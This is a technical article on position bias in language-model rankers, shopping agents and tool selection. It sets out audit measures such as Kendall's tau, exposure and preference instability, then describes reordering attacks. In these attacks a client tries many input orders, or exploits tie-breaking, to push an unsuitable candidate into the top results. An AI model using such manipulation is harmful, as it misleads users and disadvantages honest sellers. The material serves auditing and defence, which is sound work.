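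The simulation's own checks also show that the extra harm from joint learning depends heavily on these numbers. It fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7 when the agent had no biases, and to 10.6 when quality had three times the weight. The harm therefore persists under some changes in the assumptions, but its size in the simulation is weak evidence of its size with real shopping agents.

The most useful result for an operator is that sellers' learning helped buyers when bids made up as much as 67% of the platform's ranking, and harmed them only when bids decided it entirely. Affonso describes this as a switch, but the simulation tested no values between 67% and 100%, so the exact threshold is unknown. Anyone assessing a marketplace should still ask how much weight bids have in the order that reaches the model.

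### A business that answers first

Timing can also determine the order of candidates. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. A buying agent searches for businesses, messages some of them, receives proposals and pays for one.

The researchers first tested the effect of search result order by listing three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the third more often, 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

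The even results for the larger models are surprising, because GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had clear position preferences in the ACES shop. One possible reason is that search results in this market are only leads, so an agent with three of them can easily contact all three before deciding. The agent in the ACES shop had to choose directly from the list.

The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. Agents accepted the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. The researchers estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but GPT-4.1 accepted the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of only 4.5. Shares such as 13.3% (two in 15) suggest small samples, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

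A business that replies quickly can therefore beat one with a better offer. It only needs to know that replying faster helps it win, it can tell from its payments whether it won, and it can try again with every new customer. If all businesses learned this, they would have more reason to invest in faster replies than in better service.

The researchers found that some agents never waited to compare offers once they had one. This differs slightly from position bias in a list, because the agent never considers a second proposal to rank against the first. Shuffling can't help when the prompt contains only one proposal. The operator first has to make the agent wait until a deadline, and can then show it all the offers together in random order.

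Early acceptance may also explain why agents made worse purchases when searches returned more results. When the number of results rose from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers hypothesise that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers. Other causes, such as the amount of text, could also contribute.

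The businesses and customers were all invented, and neither side could learn from earlier rounds. The experiment shows that these agents reward speed, but it doesn't show how a real market would respond.

### A tool near the top of the list

An agent that needs a weather forecast may have five services to choose from. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a process much like reranking, in which a search step shortlists the tools whose descriptions best match the request and the model picks one. Providers that charge for each request earn money when the model picks their tool.

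The researchers made ten groups of five interchangeable tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times and rotated the list so that each tool appeared once in each place. They then measured position bias as

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/5|

where Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to place i. This is the share of choices that would have to move for all five places to be equal. It is 0 for a model with no position bias and 0.8 for one that always picks the same place.

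| Model | Position bias (δ) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.168 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.306 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.325 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.391 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.423 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.504 |

If all of DeepSeek's excess calls went to the tool listed first, that tool would get about 70% of the calls instead of 20%. The models generally chose tools near the top of the list more often, and position affected their choices most when no tool clearly stood out.

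A provider can't normally set the order of the list, but it writes its tool's description. If the program keeps the order of the search results, a description that matches more requests can move the tool up the list. Such a description can also make the model more likely to choose the tool. The match between request and description was the best predictor of which tool the models chose, but a regression using that match and six other features explained less than 40% of the variation in choices.

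Blankenstein and colleagues propose taking the final choice away from the model. A smaller model lists the tools that can do the job, and a program picks one at random. In their test, 99.6% of the tools the smaller model listed were suitable, but it left out about 11% of the suitable ones. It also reads the tools as a list, so an operator should check whether their order affects which ones it leaves out. The method works for interchangeable tools, but it would defeat the purpose of a ranker meant to find the best candidate.

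### How the routes compare

In the table, "no documented case" means that the studies above report no one using the route to exploit a model outside an experiment.

| Route | Who holds it | What they need to know | Strength of the evidence | Seen outside experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting an ordered list | The client of a ranking service | Nothing about the model, if they can see results and try again | Strong in experiments on rerankers, but with no test of a live service | No documented case |
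| Rising in the first search | A seller or publisher | What the retriever rewards, and whether the reranker keeps its order | Indirect, since researchers set the order themselves | Search optimisation is common, but its effect through prompt order is unmeasured |
| Assigning or selling slots | The platform | Which places the buyer's model favours | Strong for some small models, mixed for larger and newer ones | Paid placement is common, but there is no documented case of its use to exploit a model's position bias |
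| Platform and sellers learning together | Both, without any agreement | Only what has earned them money before | Weak, since the result comes from a simulation with assumed biases | No documented case |
| Answering first | A business or its agent | That speed pays | Strong within one simulated market, with models from 2025 or earlier | No documented case |
| Getting a tool listed early | Whoever assembles the list, and the provider indirectly | How the list gets its order | Strong on the effect of position, but with no test of providers moving their own tools | No documented case |

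## Measuring how much a ranker depends on order

An operator can measure order dependence by giving the ranker the same candidates in many orders and comparing the results. A full audit has five steps:

1. Fix everything except the order: the candidates' text, the instruction, the model version and the decoding settings.
2. Send one order several times to see how much the output varies by itself.
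3. Shuffle the candidates many times and compare the rankings.
4. Move one candidate through every input position while the others keep their order.
5. Compare the results with the repeated runs from step 2 and with the figures an unbiased ranker would produce.

The code around the model can undo a shuffle before the model sees the candidates. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026), a comparison of commercial ranking services, reports that Google's decision API sorts the option labels alphabetically before passing them to the model. If each label travels with its candidate, this sorting restores the same order every time, and the ranker looks perfectly stable. A tester therefore has to relabel the candidates in their new order after each shuffle, using padded labels such as p01 and p02, because p10 would otherwise sort before p2.

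Code that repairs rankings with missing candidates can also distort the measurement. Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, switched it off and allowed the model to write only labels it hadn't yet used, so every ranking was complete and came from the model alone. An operator needs this setup to study the model and the production setup to learn what rankings users get.

### How much the output varies by itself

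Testers often set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero, but this doesn't guarantee identical outputs from a hosted model. *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which models picked and ranked ten films from 250, with each of 30 prompts sent 20 times. At temperature zero, two runs on the same prompt differed on average in 27% of the ten places for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. An auditor who reshuffled the films before every run could have mistaken all of this variation for an effect of order.

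Reading scores from the model's probabilities avoids random word choice, but the scores can still differ slightly between runs. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, found that identical inputs got different scores when processed in different batches.

The remedy is a control with no reordering. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, put each question to a model in six orders, and also six times in a single order. They counted the share of questions on which the answer changed at least once, and subtracted:

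order effect = share changed across orders − share changed in repeats

On medical questions, Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed its answer 20% of the time when the evidence was reordered and 11% of the time when the order stayed the same. For Gemini-Flash 3, the rates were 21% and 15%. Subtracting the same-order rate leaves nine percentage points for Pro and six for Flash, so Pro appears more sensitive to order even though the two models' rates with reordered evidence are nearly equal.

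A ranking audit can do the same with any of the measures below. It should interleave the repeated and shuffled runs, because a provider may update the model between separate batches.

Subtraction works poorly when the output is very random, because the noise hides the effect. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example using logic problems whose presentation was changed. A nine-billion-parameter model gave the same answer on 64.8% of repeated prompts and 57.3% of re-presented ones, a gap of 7.5 points. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 93.7% and 73.3%, so the gap grew to 20.4 points even though the model had become more consistent on both measures. It therefore makes sense to audit first at the lowest temperature and then at the production setting.

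### Comparing two rankings with Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders, then for K candidates without ties

τ = (C − D) / [K(K − 1)/2]

Suppose a ranker returns four hotels as A, B, C, D on one run and as C, D, A, B on another. Of the six pairs, the rankings agree on two (A–B and C–D) and disagree on four (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D), so tau is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33.

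An audit with M shuffles averages τ over every pair of the M rankings, and then over all candidate lists. The share of candidate pairs that change order between two rankings is (1 − τ)/2, which is often easier to grasp. The fine-tuned Llama reranker of Zhang and colleagues had an average τ of 0.845 on films, 0.661 on fashion and 0.563 on books. A list of 25 candidates has 300 pairs, so the rankings from two shuffles typically disagreed on about 23 pairs for films and 66 for books. Rerankers with a low τ were also easier to exploit by reordering.

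Tau gives every pair the same weight. Swapping the first two hotels and swapping the last two both give a tau of 0.67, but only the first swap changes the winner. An operator who cares about the top of the list should also report how often the winner, or the set of top k candidates, changes. Tau also doesn't show which input positions give a candidate an advantage.

An audit should state its tie-breaking rule and the share of pairs that tie, because the rule can change how much a ranker appears to depend on order. In experiments by Frohmann and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave the same score to nearly half of all candidate pairs. When the task was to pick the best and worst answers from a set, the picks changed between two orders 85.1% of the time if the program left tied candidates in their input order, and 48.9% of the time if it broke ties by a fixed rule unrelated to order. Much of the apparent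 instability therefore came from how the program sorted ties. A fixed rule, however, makes tied candidates look stably ranked even though the model gave them the same score.

### Exposure by input position

The same shuffles show which input positions lead to the top. Bito and colleagues define the top-k exposure of input position p as

E_k(p) = probability that the candidate placed at p finishes in the top k

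Values above the unbiased baseline of k/K mark the positions worth having.

A flat result doesn't prove that a ranker ignores order, however. Suppose a ranker treats the four hotels like this:

| Input order | Ranking returned | Input position of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D | A B C D | 1 |
| B C D A | C D A B | 2 |
| C D A B | A B C D | 3 |
| D A B C | C D A B | 4 |

Each input position supplies the winner once, so every position has a top-1 exposure of 25%. Every position also has a top-2 exposure of 50% and a top-3 exposure of 75%. A perfect ranker that always returned A, B, C, D would give the same figures in this test, but here the winner switches between A and C when only the input order changes. Of the six possible pairs of runs, two match exactly and four have a tau of −0.33, for an average of 0.11.

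Exposure is flat because the hotels benefit from opposite positions. A ranks first when listed in position 1 or 3 and third when listed in position 2 or 4, while C does the reverse, so averaging cancels the two effects. Something similar happens with real models. Bito and colleagues tested a correction method that flattened exposure on film lists but left tau below 0.13.

### Whether preferences between candidates hold

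Bito and colleagues propose two further measures based on the preferences behind the rankings. Both use q(i, j), the share of shuffles in which candidate i finishes above candidate j.

Pairwise preference instability (PPI) shows whether that preference depends on where the two candidates sit in the input. The tester divides the input into regions, such as front, middle and end, and works out q separately for each combination of regions. Then

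PPI(i, j) = highest q(i, j) − lowest q(i, j) across the combinations

and the overall figure is the average over all pairs. It is 0 if the regions make no difference and 1 if every pair reverses completely. Three open models with no correction for position bias scored between 0.39 and 0.54 on lists of 25 films or books.

Regions have to be coarse because each exact pair of positions would come up too rarely, but coarse regions can hide real changes. We can divide the hotel lists into a front half and a back half. A beats D when A is in front and D is at the back, but loses when both are at the back, so PPI(A, D) is 1. The order of A and C in the ranking also changes, and each wins half the runs. But each hotel wins once in the two orders that put A in front and C at the back, and once in the two that put C in front. Both combinations give a q of 0.5, so PPI(A, C) is 0.

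Small samples cause the opposite problem. Twenty shuffles spread over nine combinations of regions leave about two observations for each. If a close pair, A and B, changes order because of a third candidate's position, A will very probably win every time in one combination and never in another. PPI is then near 1 even though the regions of A and B had no effect. PPI values from audits with different numbers of shuffles are therefore not comparable.

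Global preference inconsistency (GPI) measures how badly the results fit any single ranking. For a proposed ranking σ, the tester adds up how often the shuffles contradict it:

D(σ) = sum of [1 − q(i, j)] over all pairs in which σ puts i above j

GPI = smallest possible D(σ) / [K(K − 1)/2]

For the hotels, A, B, C, D fits as well as any other ranking. No run contradicts A–B or C–D, and half the runs contradict each of the other four pairs, so GPI is (4 × 0.5)/6, or 0.33. The highest possible value is 0.5, because a ranking that fits worse than that can be reversed to fit better. The three open models scored between 0.10 and 0.14. Long lists have too many possible rankings to check, so Bito and colleagues start by ranking the candidates by total wins, then swap pairs until no swap improves the fit.

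GPI is calculated without regard to input position, so a ranker that answers at random will also have a high GPI. This is another reason to compute it for the repeated runs too. In Bito and colleagues' experiments, the compared methods ranked in the same order on PPI, GPI and tau for every model and dataset. An operator with little time can therefore start with tau and exposure, then use PPI and GPI to find out which candidates keep changing places.

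### Moving one candidate through the list

Shuffling moves every candidate at once, whereas a position curve isolates the effect of moving one target candidate. It averages the target's output rank over N lists:

R(p) = (1/N) × sum of the target's output ranks when it sits at input position p

range = highest R(p) − lowest R(p)

The range is measured in output ranks, so it shows directly how many ranks a candidate can gain from a good input position. Zhang and colleagues' reranker had a range of 3.09 on films, 4.12 on fashion and 6.62 on books.

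The curve has the same weakness as exposure. In the hotel example, the average output rank is 2.5 at every input position, so the curve's range is 0. Zhang and colleagues drew separate curves for candidates of different relevance, and an operator can also group candidates by text length, price or seller.

### How many lists and how many orders

Published studies give a rough guide to how many rankings a test needs. Bito and colleagues shuffled the candidates 20 times for each query. Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 candidate lists to measure tau and 300 to plot position curves. Moving one target candidate through 25 positions in each of 300 lists takes 7,500 rankings, and shuffling each of 2,000 lists 20 times would take 40,000.

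Chance alone produces peaks and dips in a curve of exposure by position. With 25 candidates, an unbiased ranker would give each position a top-5 exposure of 20%. With 300 independent observations per position, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, and the best and worst positions would typically differ by about nine points even without bias.

A permutation test shows whether a spread is larger than chance would produce. The tester randomly reassigns the results to positions within each list, recomputes the spread, and repeats this thousands of times to see how often the reshuffled spread is at least as large as the original. *Maya a1* applied such a test to a question with 12 options, using 24 random orders for each of 270 items. One model's accuracy varied by 4.5 points with the position of the right answer, far more than chance would explain. A version trained on shuffled options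 had a spread of only 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance, but its answer still changed with the order on 10.7% of items.

If the budget is limited, it is usually better to test more lists than to shuffle each one more times. A few shuffles per list give a fair estimate of average instability over many lists, but they don't reliably show which lists are unstable. Du measured instability on two orders of each list and checked whether it predicted instability on four new ones. Across two models and two recommendation datasets, the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.28. When the four orders included the original two, it rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 because the two measurements shared data. Anyone who flags risky queries from a few shuffles should check the flags on new orders.

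Margins of error should also come from resampling lists, not individual runs. Buecheler and colleagues ran 1,152 trials per condition in their shopping experiment, but used only six product pairs. Running more trials on those six pairs would reveal little about how order affects other pairs.

Some measures, unlike average tau, grow with the number of orders tested. For example, the share of questions whose answer ever changes can rise but never fall as a tester tries more orders. Paruchuri and colleagues found that three orders revealed most, but not all, of the changes that six did. Any such measure needs to be reported with the number of orders used.

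### Which orders to use

A common shortcut is to rotate the list, so that A, B, C becomes B, C, A and then C, A, B. This puts each candidate in every position using only three orderings. But if the list is read as a circle, B always follows A, C always follows B, and A always follows C. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, prove that rotations therefore can't detect one kind of order effect, in which A gains from coming before B, B from coming before C, and C from coming before A. In tests of seven open models on questions with six options, rotations missed between 5% and 14% of the variation due to order.

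Including reversed orders closes this gap. For four candidates, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each candidate in each position once, and two of them are the other two backwards. They take no more runs than four rotations. With six options, sets built this way captured 91% to 98% of the variation, compared with 86% to 95% for rotations. Random shuffles don't have this particular gap, and they are the practical choice for lists of 25.

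### Which lists to test

Position tends to matter most between closely matched candidates, so an audit should report close and clear cases separately. The operator can judge closeness from human relevance labels or from average scores over many shuffles.

Swaps between near-tied candidates can still do harm. If two equally good hotels trade places, the traveller loses nothing, but one hotel loses a booking.

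Real lists match what the ranker handles in use, but the operator often doesn't know the right answer for them. Constructed lists can include a known right answer, but they are less realistic. Lyu and Xia (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking*, built lists of 20 to 200 products by combining the product a shopper chose next with the wrong products that the retriever rated highest, so the alternatives were plausible. Du used both constructed lists and untouched retriever lists and kept the results separate. It is sensible to use constructed lists to measure the effect on quality and real lists to measure how often rankings change.

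Results differ between catalogues and between model versions, so an operator can keep a fixed set of lists and orders for each catalogue and rerun it at every known update. Rerunning it at regular intervals between updates helps catch unannounced changes.

### Results that look reassuring but aren't

Search teams usually judge a ranker by a relevance score such as nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results sit nearer the top of the first ten. This score can stay steady while the rankings change substantially. Frohmann and colleagues trained five versions of a model whose relevance scores differed by no more than 0.010. They then reshuffled the candidates and compared the sets of documents that scored above a fixed threshold in each order. They measured overlap as the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either, so two sets of ten that share eight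 documents have an overlap of about 0.67. The overlap was 0.66 for the least stable version and 0.84 for the most stable.

Lyu and Xia found the same with two commercial decision models. Average nDCG@10 didn't differ significantly between orders, but the results for individual shoppers varied substantially, with gains for some offsetting losses for others. Those individual changes matter to a seller who cares about one product.

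A test that always uses the retriever's order can't show whether a ranker depends on order. A ranker that returned its input unchanged would score exactly as well as the retriever, so it could appear competent if the retriever were good. The usual order isn't a neutral reference either. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested each question in its original order, reversed, and in six random orders, without assuming that the original was the least biased.

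Balanced designs can hide position bias when results are averaged over positions. As the headphone example showed, a model that always picks the first of two products chooses each one half the time, which looks like indifference. The average can also mislead when the model's choice does depend on the products. In Buecheler and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, the sentence "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6% of a product's price on average. It was worth 6.1% when the product came first and 0.9% when it came second, so an audit that publishes only the average gives a figure that applies in neither position.

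## Testing whether reordering alone can promote a candidate

Changing the input order can alter a ranking a lot without moving any one candidate up much. To find out whether someone could exploit the changes, a tester has to act as the attacker by picking a candidate that doesn't belong near the top, trying many input orders and seeing how high it ranks. This reordering attack changes only the input order, not the candidates' text, the instruction or the model.

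*Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model With Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (2023) applied the same idea to multiple-choice questions. When the attacker chose the order of the answer options, the accuracy of Llama2-7B fell from 52% to 16%. Promoting a product is harder because the attacker needs the model to favour one particular candidate, whereas any wrong answer was enough in the multiple-choice attack.

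The main test on rankers is the July 2026 study by Zhang, Cheng and Chen. Their attacker is a client who submits a list of 25 candidates to a ranking service, sees the ranking and can submit the list again in a different order. The attacker drew the orders at random, and the number it could try, called the attack budget, was at most 50.

Each target was a candidate with no recorded relevance. Zhang and colleagues based relevance on ratings that users gave later, and assigned a label of 0 to candidates the user hadn't rated. These unrated candidates came from the retriever's other suggestions or from the rest of the catalogue. Because the user might still have liked an item labelled 0, a successful attack shows that a candidate gained a place through order alone, but not that it was a bad recommendation.

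The researchers fine-tuned eight open models as rankers and tested each on films, Amazon fashion and Amazon books, which gives 24 combinations of model and catalogue.

### When a promotion counts

The study summarises each target by its average rank over the tested orders and its best rank in any of them. Ranks start at 0, so the top five are ranks 0 to 4. For a given k:

Into@k = share of targets with best rank < k

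promo@k = share of targets with best rank < k and average rank ≥ k

Suppose a target has an average rank of 7.2 and a best rank of 4. It counts for both Into@5 and promo@5, because its average rank is outside the top five but at least one order moves it into the top five. A target with an average rank of 4.1 and a best rank of 1 counts only for Into@5, because its average rank is already in the top five.

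For the reranker built on Llama-3.2-3B, Into@5 on films was 27.3% and promo@5 was 12.0%. The difference, 15.3% of targets, had an average rank inside the top five without any attack. These targets reflect either ordinary ranking errors or films the user would have liked but never rated.

Because of the cut-off at k, a target with an average rank of 5.1 counts as promoted if one of 50 tries puts it in the top five, even though it may get there in nearly half of all random orders. The cut-off also excludes the target that rose from 4.1 to 1, although a gain of three places near the top could be worth a lot to a seller. An operator whose system picks a single winner should therefore also measure promo@1.

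### What a larger budget buys

The success rate of the Llama-3.2-3B reranker on films grew with the budget:

| Orders tried | promo@5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 9.0% |
| 20 | 10.3% |
| 50 | 12.0% |

The average rank in these figures covers all 50 orders. With only one order, a target's average and best rank would be the same, and promo@5 would always be zero.

Fifty tries promoted 12% of targets. If every target had the same 2.3% chance on each independent try, about 69% would have been promoted, so the risk is concentrated in a minority of targets. These are probably the ones that normally rank just below the top five, since the search raised targets by only 3.34 places on average.

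Limiting the number of requests is a weak defence against reordering. Letting a client try five orders instead of 50 would prevent fewer than half of the promotions. Allowing only one would prevent about four fifths, but the service would then have to recognise the same list when a client resubmits it in a new order.

### Larger models are not safer

This table gives promo@5 with 50 orders for all eight rankers, from the smallest to the largest:

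| Model | Films | Fashion | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13.0% | 35.3% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.0% | 22.7% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.0% | 29.7% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.0% | 38.7% | 49.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.7% | 26.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.7% | 31.7% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 27.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.0% | 27.3% | 47.7% |

Susceptibility to reordering doesn't fall steadily as models get larger. Within the Qwen3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the smallest one on films and slightly better on books. Many of the differences on films could be due to chance, because with 300 targets, a result of 12% has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points.

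Models that ranked better weren't better protected either. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, nDCG@10 on books rose from 0.534 to 0.633, while promo@5 barely changed. Mistral-7B was the best at ranking films and also the easiest to exploit on them. Upgrading to a larger or more accurate model may therefore not protect against reordering attacks.

The catalogue mattered far more than the model. The lowest figure for books, 42.7%, is above the highest for fashion and nearly three times the highest for films. But this pattern may not hold for every model. The untrained models that Bito and colleagues tested were slightly more stable on books than on films, so the same attack might work better on films with those models.

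### Moving a candidate against rewriting it

Putting a film in a favourable position raised it 1.86 places on average, while adding the user's favourite genre to its text raised it 0.33. When Zhang and colleagues made both changes together, the two effects hardly interacted, so someone who did both could expect to gain roughly the sum, about 2.2 places.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave language models up to ten product descriptions and asked for the best five. They tried to make descriptions more appealing, for example by using a more authoritative tone, adding statistics or putting a short summary at the top. Separately, they moved a randomly chosen product to the front of the prompt without changing its text. The table shows how many places a product gained in GPT-4o mini's answer after each change.

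| Change | Retail | Video games | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place in the prompt | 2.77 | 1.89 | 1.60 |
| Best text edit | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

With Claude 3.5 Haiku, listing a product first raised its rank by between 0.61 and 1.61 places. No edit to a product's description produced a statistically significant gain, and most edits lowered the product's rank.

Both models are now old, and the edits were honest improvements. Text written to manipulate a ranker can have a much larger effect. In *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), several attacks that optimised a document's wording lifted it from tenth place to an average rank of about 3.25. The comparisons therefore support only the conclusion that position can outweigh ordinary editing, and do not justify moving effort away from checking the text.

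### What a stability score can predict

The less stable a ranker was under random shuffles, as measured by Kendall's tau, the more often the reordering attack succeeded. Across the 24 combinations of model and catalogue, the correlation between tau and promo@5 was −0.974, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Tau could therefore help predict whether an attack will succeed, and measuring it is less work than running the attack.

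Much of this near-perfect figure comes from differences between the catalogues. Film rankers are all fairly stable and hard to exploit, and book rankers are all unstable and easy to exploit. The two groups are so far apart that a line through them fits well even if tau says little about the models within each group. The correlations within single catalogues are weaker:

| Combinations included | Correlation |
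|---|---|
| All 24 | −0.974 |
| Books only (8) | −0.857 |
| Fashion only (8) | −0.812 |
| Films only (8) | −0.541 |
| All 24, adjusted for catalogue | −0.776 |

With only eight models, the film result could easily be chance (p = 0.17). The film rankers also had similar promo@5 figures, which left little variation for tau to explain. Squaring the correlations shows that tau accounts for about 95% of the variation across all combinations, but 60% after the adjustment for catalogue.

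The correlation between promo@5 and tau is unsurprising, since promo@5 records the best result for one candidate among the changes that tau measures. It is useful because it shows that the measure that needs less compute can substitute for the other, but it doesn't explain why a ranker is exploitable.

An auditor who finds a low tau can reasonably expect a reordering attack to work. A high tau is weaker evidence of safety, because the Llama-3.2-3B reranker had a tau of 0.845 on films and the attack still promoted 12% of targets. A small difference in tau is not a good basis for choosing between two models for the same catalogue. Using the study's trend to predict promo@5 for a different kind of ranker is also risky, because all 24 combinations shared the same list length and attack budget.

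A relationship between averages also doesn't identify which individual lists are at risk. Du found that instability on two orders of a list barely predicted instability on new orders, and using four orders instead of two clearly improved the prediction in only one of four combinations of model and dataset. Tau therefore can't show an operator which searches to protect, though it can help them decide which rankers to test with an attack.

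### Favoured positions and lucky orders

The main weakness of promo@k is that any kind of instability raises it, because it takes the best of many tries. For example, one imaginary ranker returns its input unchanged, and another gives every input order its own arbitrary ranking. With the second, no input position is better than another. With 25 candidates, a random order puts a given target in the top five 20% of the time under either ranker. After 50 random orders, the chance of at least one success is more than 99.99% (1 − 0.8⁵⁰), so both have a promo@5 of almost 100%.

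These rankers require very different attacks. Anyone who can put a product first on the list can exploit the copying ranker in one try, without seeing the output. Putting a product first doesn't help with the arbitrary ranker, which can be exploited only by someone who can see the results and choose among them.

Real rankers fall in between. On films, the target gained 1.86 places from a favourable position alone and 3.34 from the best of 50 random orders. The two gains are measured from different starting points, but they suggest that a good part of the attack's success came from the arrangement of the other candidates and from picking the best result. Instability alone could produce the larger gain. If a target's rank were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 places, the best of 50 draws would be about 3.4 places better than the average, even if no position were favoured.

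For a service whose clients submit their own lists and see the results, the mixture doesn't matter, because such a client can exploit both parts. That operator can take promo@k at face value. It overstates the risk from a seller who can influence the order but can't see what the model returns. In that case the operator can run a planned attack instead:

1. Find the best input position using one set of lists.
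2. Take fresh lists and put each target in that position once, with the other candidates shuffled.
3. Compare how often the target enters the top five with how often it does so from a random position.

The planned attack would succeed every time against the copying ranker and 20% of the time against the arbitrary one, the same rate as if the candidate were placed at random.

Removing the favoured positions therefore doesn't prevent the attack. The correction method mentioned earlier flattened exposure but left tau below 0.13. It also put relevant items in the top five more often than the other methods Bito and colleagues compared. An operator who checked only accuracy and exposure would approve it, even though a client with 50 tries could probably promote almost any candidate.

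Random variation in a hosted model's output can also produce lucky results. Mambwe (2026), in *Permutation-based Reasoning and Intelligence Search Method (PRISM)*, points out that the best of many noisy measurements is biased upwards. A tester can use the control with no reordering here too, by sending one order 50 times and computing promo@k for those runs. Rerunning each winning order a few times then shows whether it promotes the target reliably or did so only once by chance.

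### Would a better search find more?

Fifty orders are a tiny sample of the ways to arrange 25 candidates, so Zhang and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. A better search might find more effective orders.

One experiment suggests that reordering alone can promote a candidate. Chen, Shen and colleagues (*PEARL*, 2025) attacked Llama-3-8B by rearranging the worked examples in its prompt. They used no more than six examples, so they could test every order, at most 720 per question. The worst order reduced the quality score by at least half on more than 50% of the questions in one task and more than 80% in another. They then trained a small network to propose a damaging order directly, and its success rate came close to that of the exhaustive search.

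That attacker's network was trained against the model itself and given the correct answer, advantages that a client of a ranking service wouldn't have. Its aim was to make the model answer incorrectly, not to promote a candidate. The result is best read as a warning about attackers who have a copy of the model, a realistic threat when a service runs on open weights.

More sophisticated search methods don't always beat random search, though. Mambwe tested all 720 orders of six instructions in a prompt for school mathematics problems. Accuracy ranged from 6.3% to 96.9%, and 60 of the orders reached the maximum. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly makes small changes to the best orders so far, took 9.9 tries on average to find one of those 60. Random search took 10.8, which isn't a clear difference. On another problem with 5,040 possible orders, the evolutionary search found a best order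 in 19 of 40 runs, and random search found one in 30.

According to Mambwe, the deciding factor is whether a small change to a good order usually gives another good order. A tester can check this on a ranker by taking many different orders, swapping two candidates in each, and measuring how closely the target's rank before the swap predicts its rank afterwards. If the two ranks are almost unrelated, random search is a fair test.

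When a ranker strongly favours one position, an attacker can do better than random reordering without a sophisticated search. A random order puts the target in any given position one time in 25, so 50 random orders put it in the best position about twice. An attacker who knows that position can put the target there every time and use all 50 tries to rearrange the other candidates. A defender's test should use some of its tries the same way.

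A high promo@k that persists across reruns shows that a ranker can be exploited, but a low score from random search shows only that a simple attack with that budget usually failed.

### Larger and commercial models

All eight rankers in the study were open models of at most 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned with the same method, so the figures of 12% and 57% don't carry over to a prompted frontier model. Other experiments show that the rankings of larger and commercial models also depend on candidate order, but none of these experiments measured promo@k.

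Liu and colleagues tested ten decision models, which choose from a list of options. Eight were open models with up to 27 billion parameters, and two were commercial models from OpenAI and TypeSafe AI. On difficult knowledge questions, the share a model answered correctly in every tested order was 13.5% to 64.2% lower than its average accuracy. Larger models tended to be more robust, but this drop was only about three points smaller for the 27-billion-parameter model than for one with 2.2 billion.

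The problem also appeared to grow with the number of options. OpenAI's model kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options and 44.2% with 151. Part of this drop may come from the test itself. It tried as many orders as there were options, and trying 151 orders instead of four would by itself have revealed more failures.

Frohmann and colleagues also tested two models they hadn't trained, measuring how much the set of documents scoring above a fixed threshold overlapped between orders. The average overlap was 0.707 for GPT-5.4 and 0.667 for jina-reranker-v3, a model built for reranking. GPT-5.4 ran at its provider's default settings, so some of its variation may be random rather than due to order.

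Commercial decision models used as rerankers differ widely in how sensitive they are to candidate order. *Decision Models as Rerankers* put all the candidates into one multiple-choice question and shuffled them. On a set of scientific claims, nDCG@10 fell by 0.345 for Nace's Drex Max v1.1, from 0.525 to 0.180. It fell by 0.130 for Perplexity Decider v1.2 and by 0.049 for the next version of Decider.

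That study advises operators to keep the first-stage order. This is reasonable when the operator runs the retriever and nobody can manipulate its ranking, but it fails when the list comes from a client with an interest in the result. Commercial reranking services accept a query and a list of candidates from the client, so they normally give clients the control over order that Zhang and colleagues assumed. Services that score each candidate separately aren't exposed to reordering.

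Ties can make the attack even easier. Some decision models give many candidates the same near-zero score. If the program leaves tied candidates in their input order, a client can make a target win every tie by listing it first, so the tie-breaking rule should be one the client can't influence.

### When the attacker can't choose among results

To carry out the attack, someone must be able to control the order and see the output. Most marketplace sellers can do neither, so the figure for a single random order is more relevant to them than the figure for 50. For films, the single-order figure was 2.3%, which is roughly how often a target that belonged outside the top five got in by luck.

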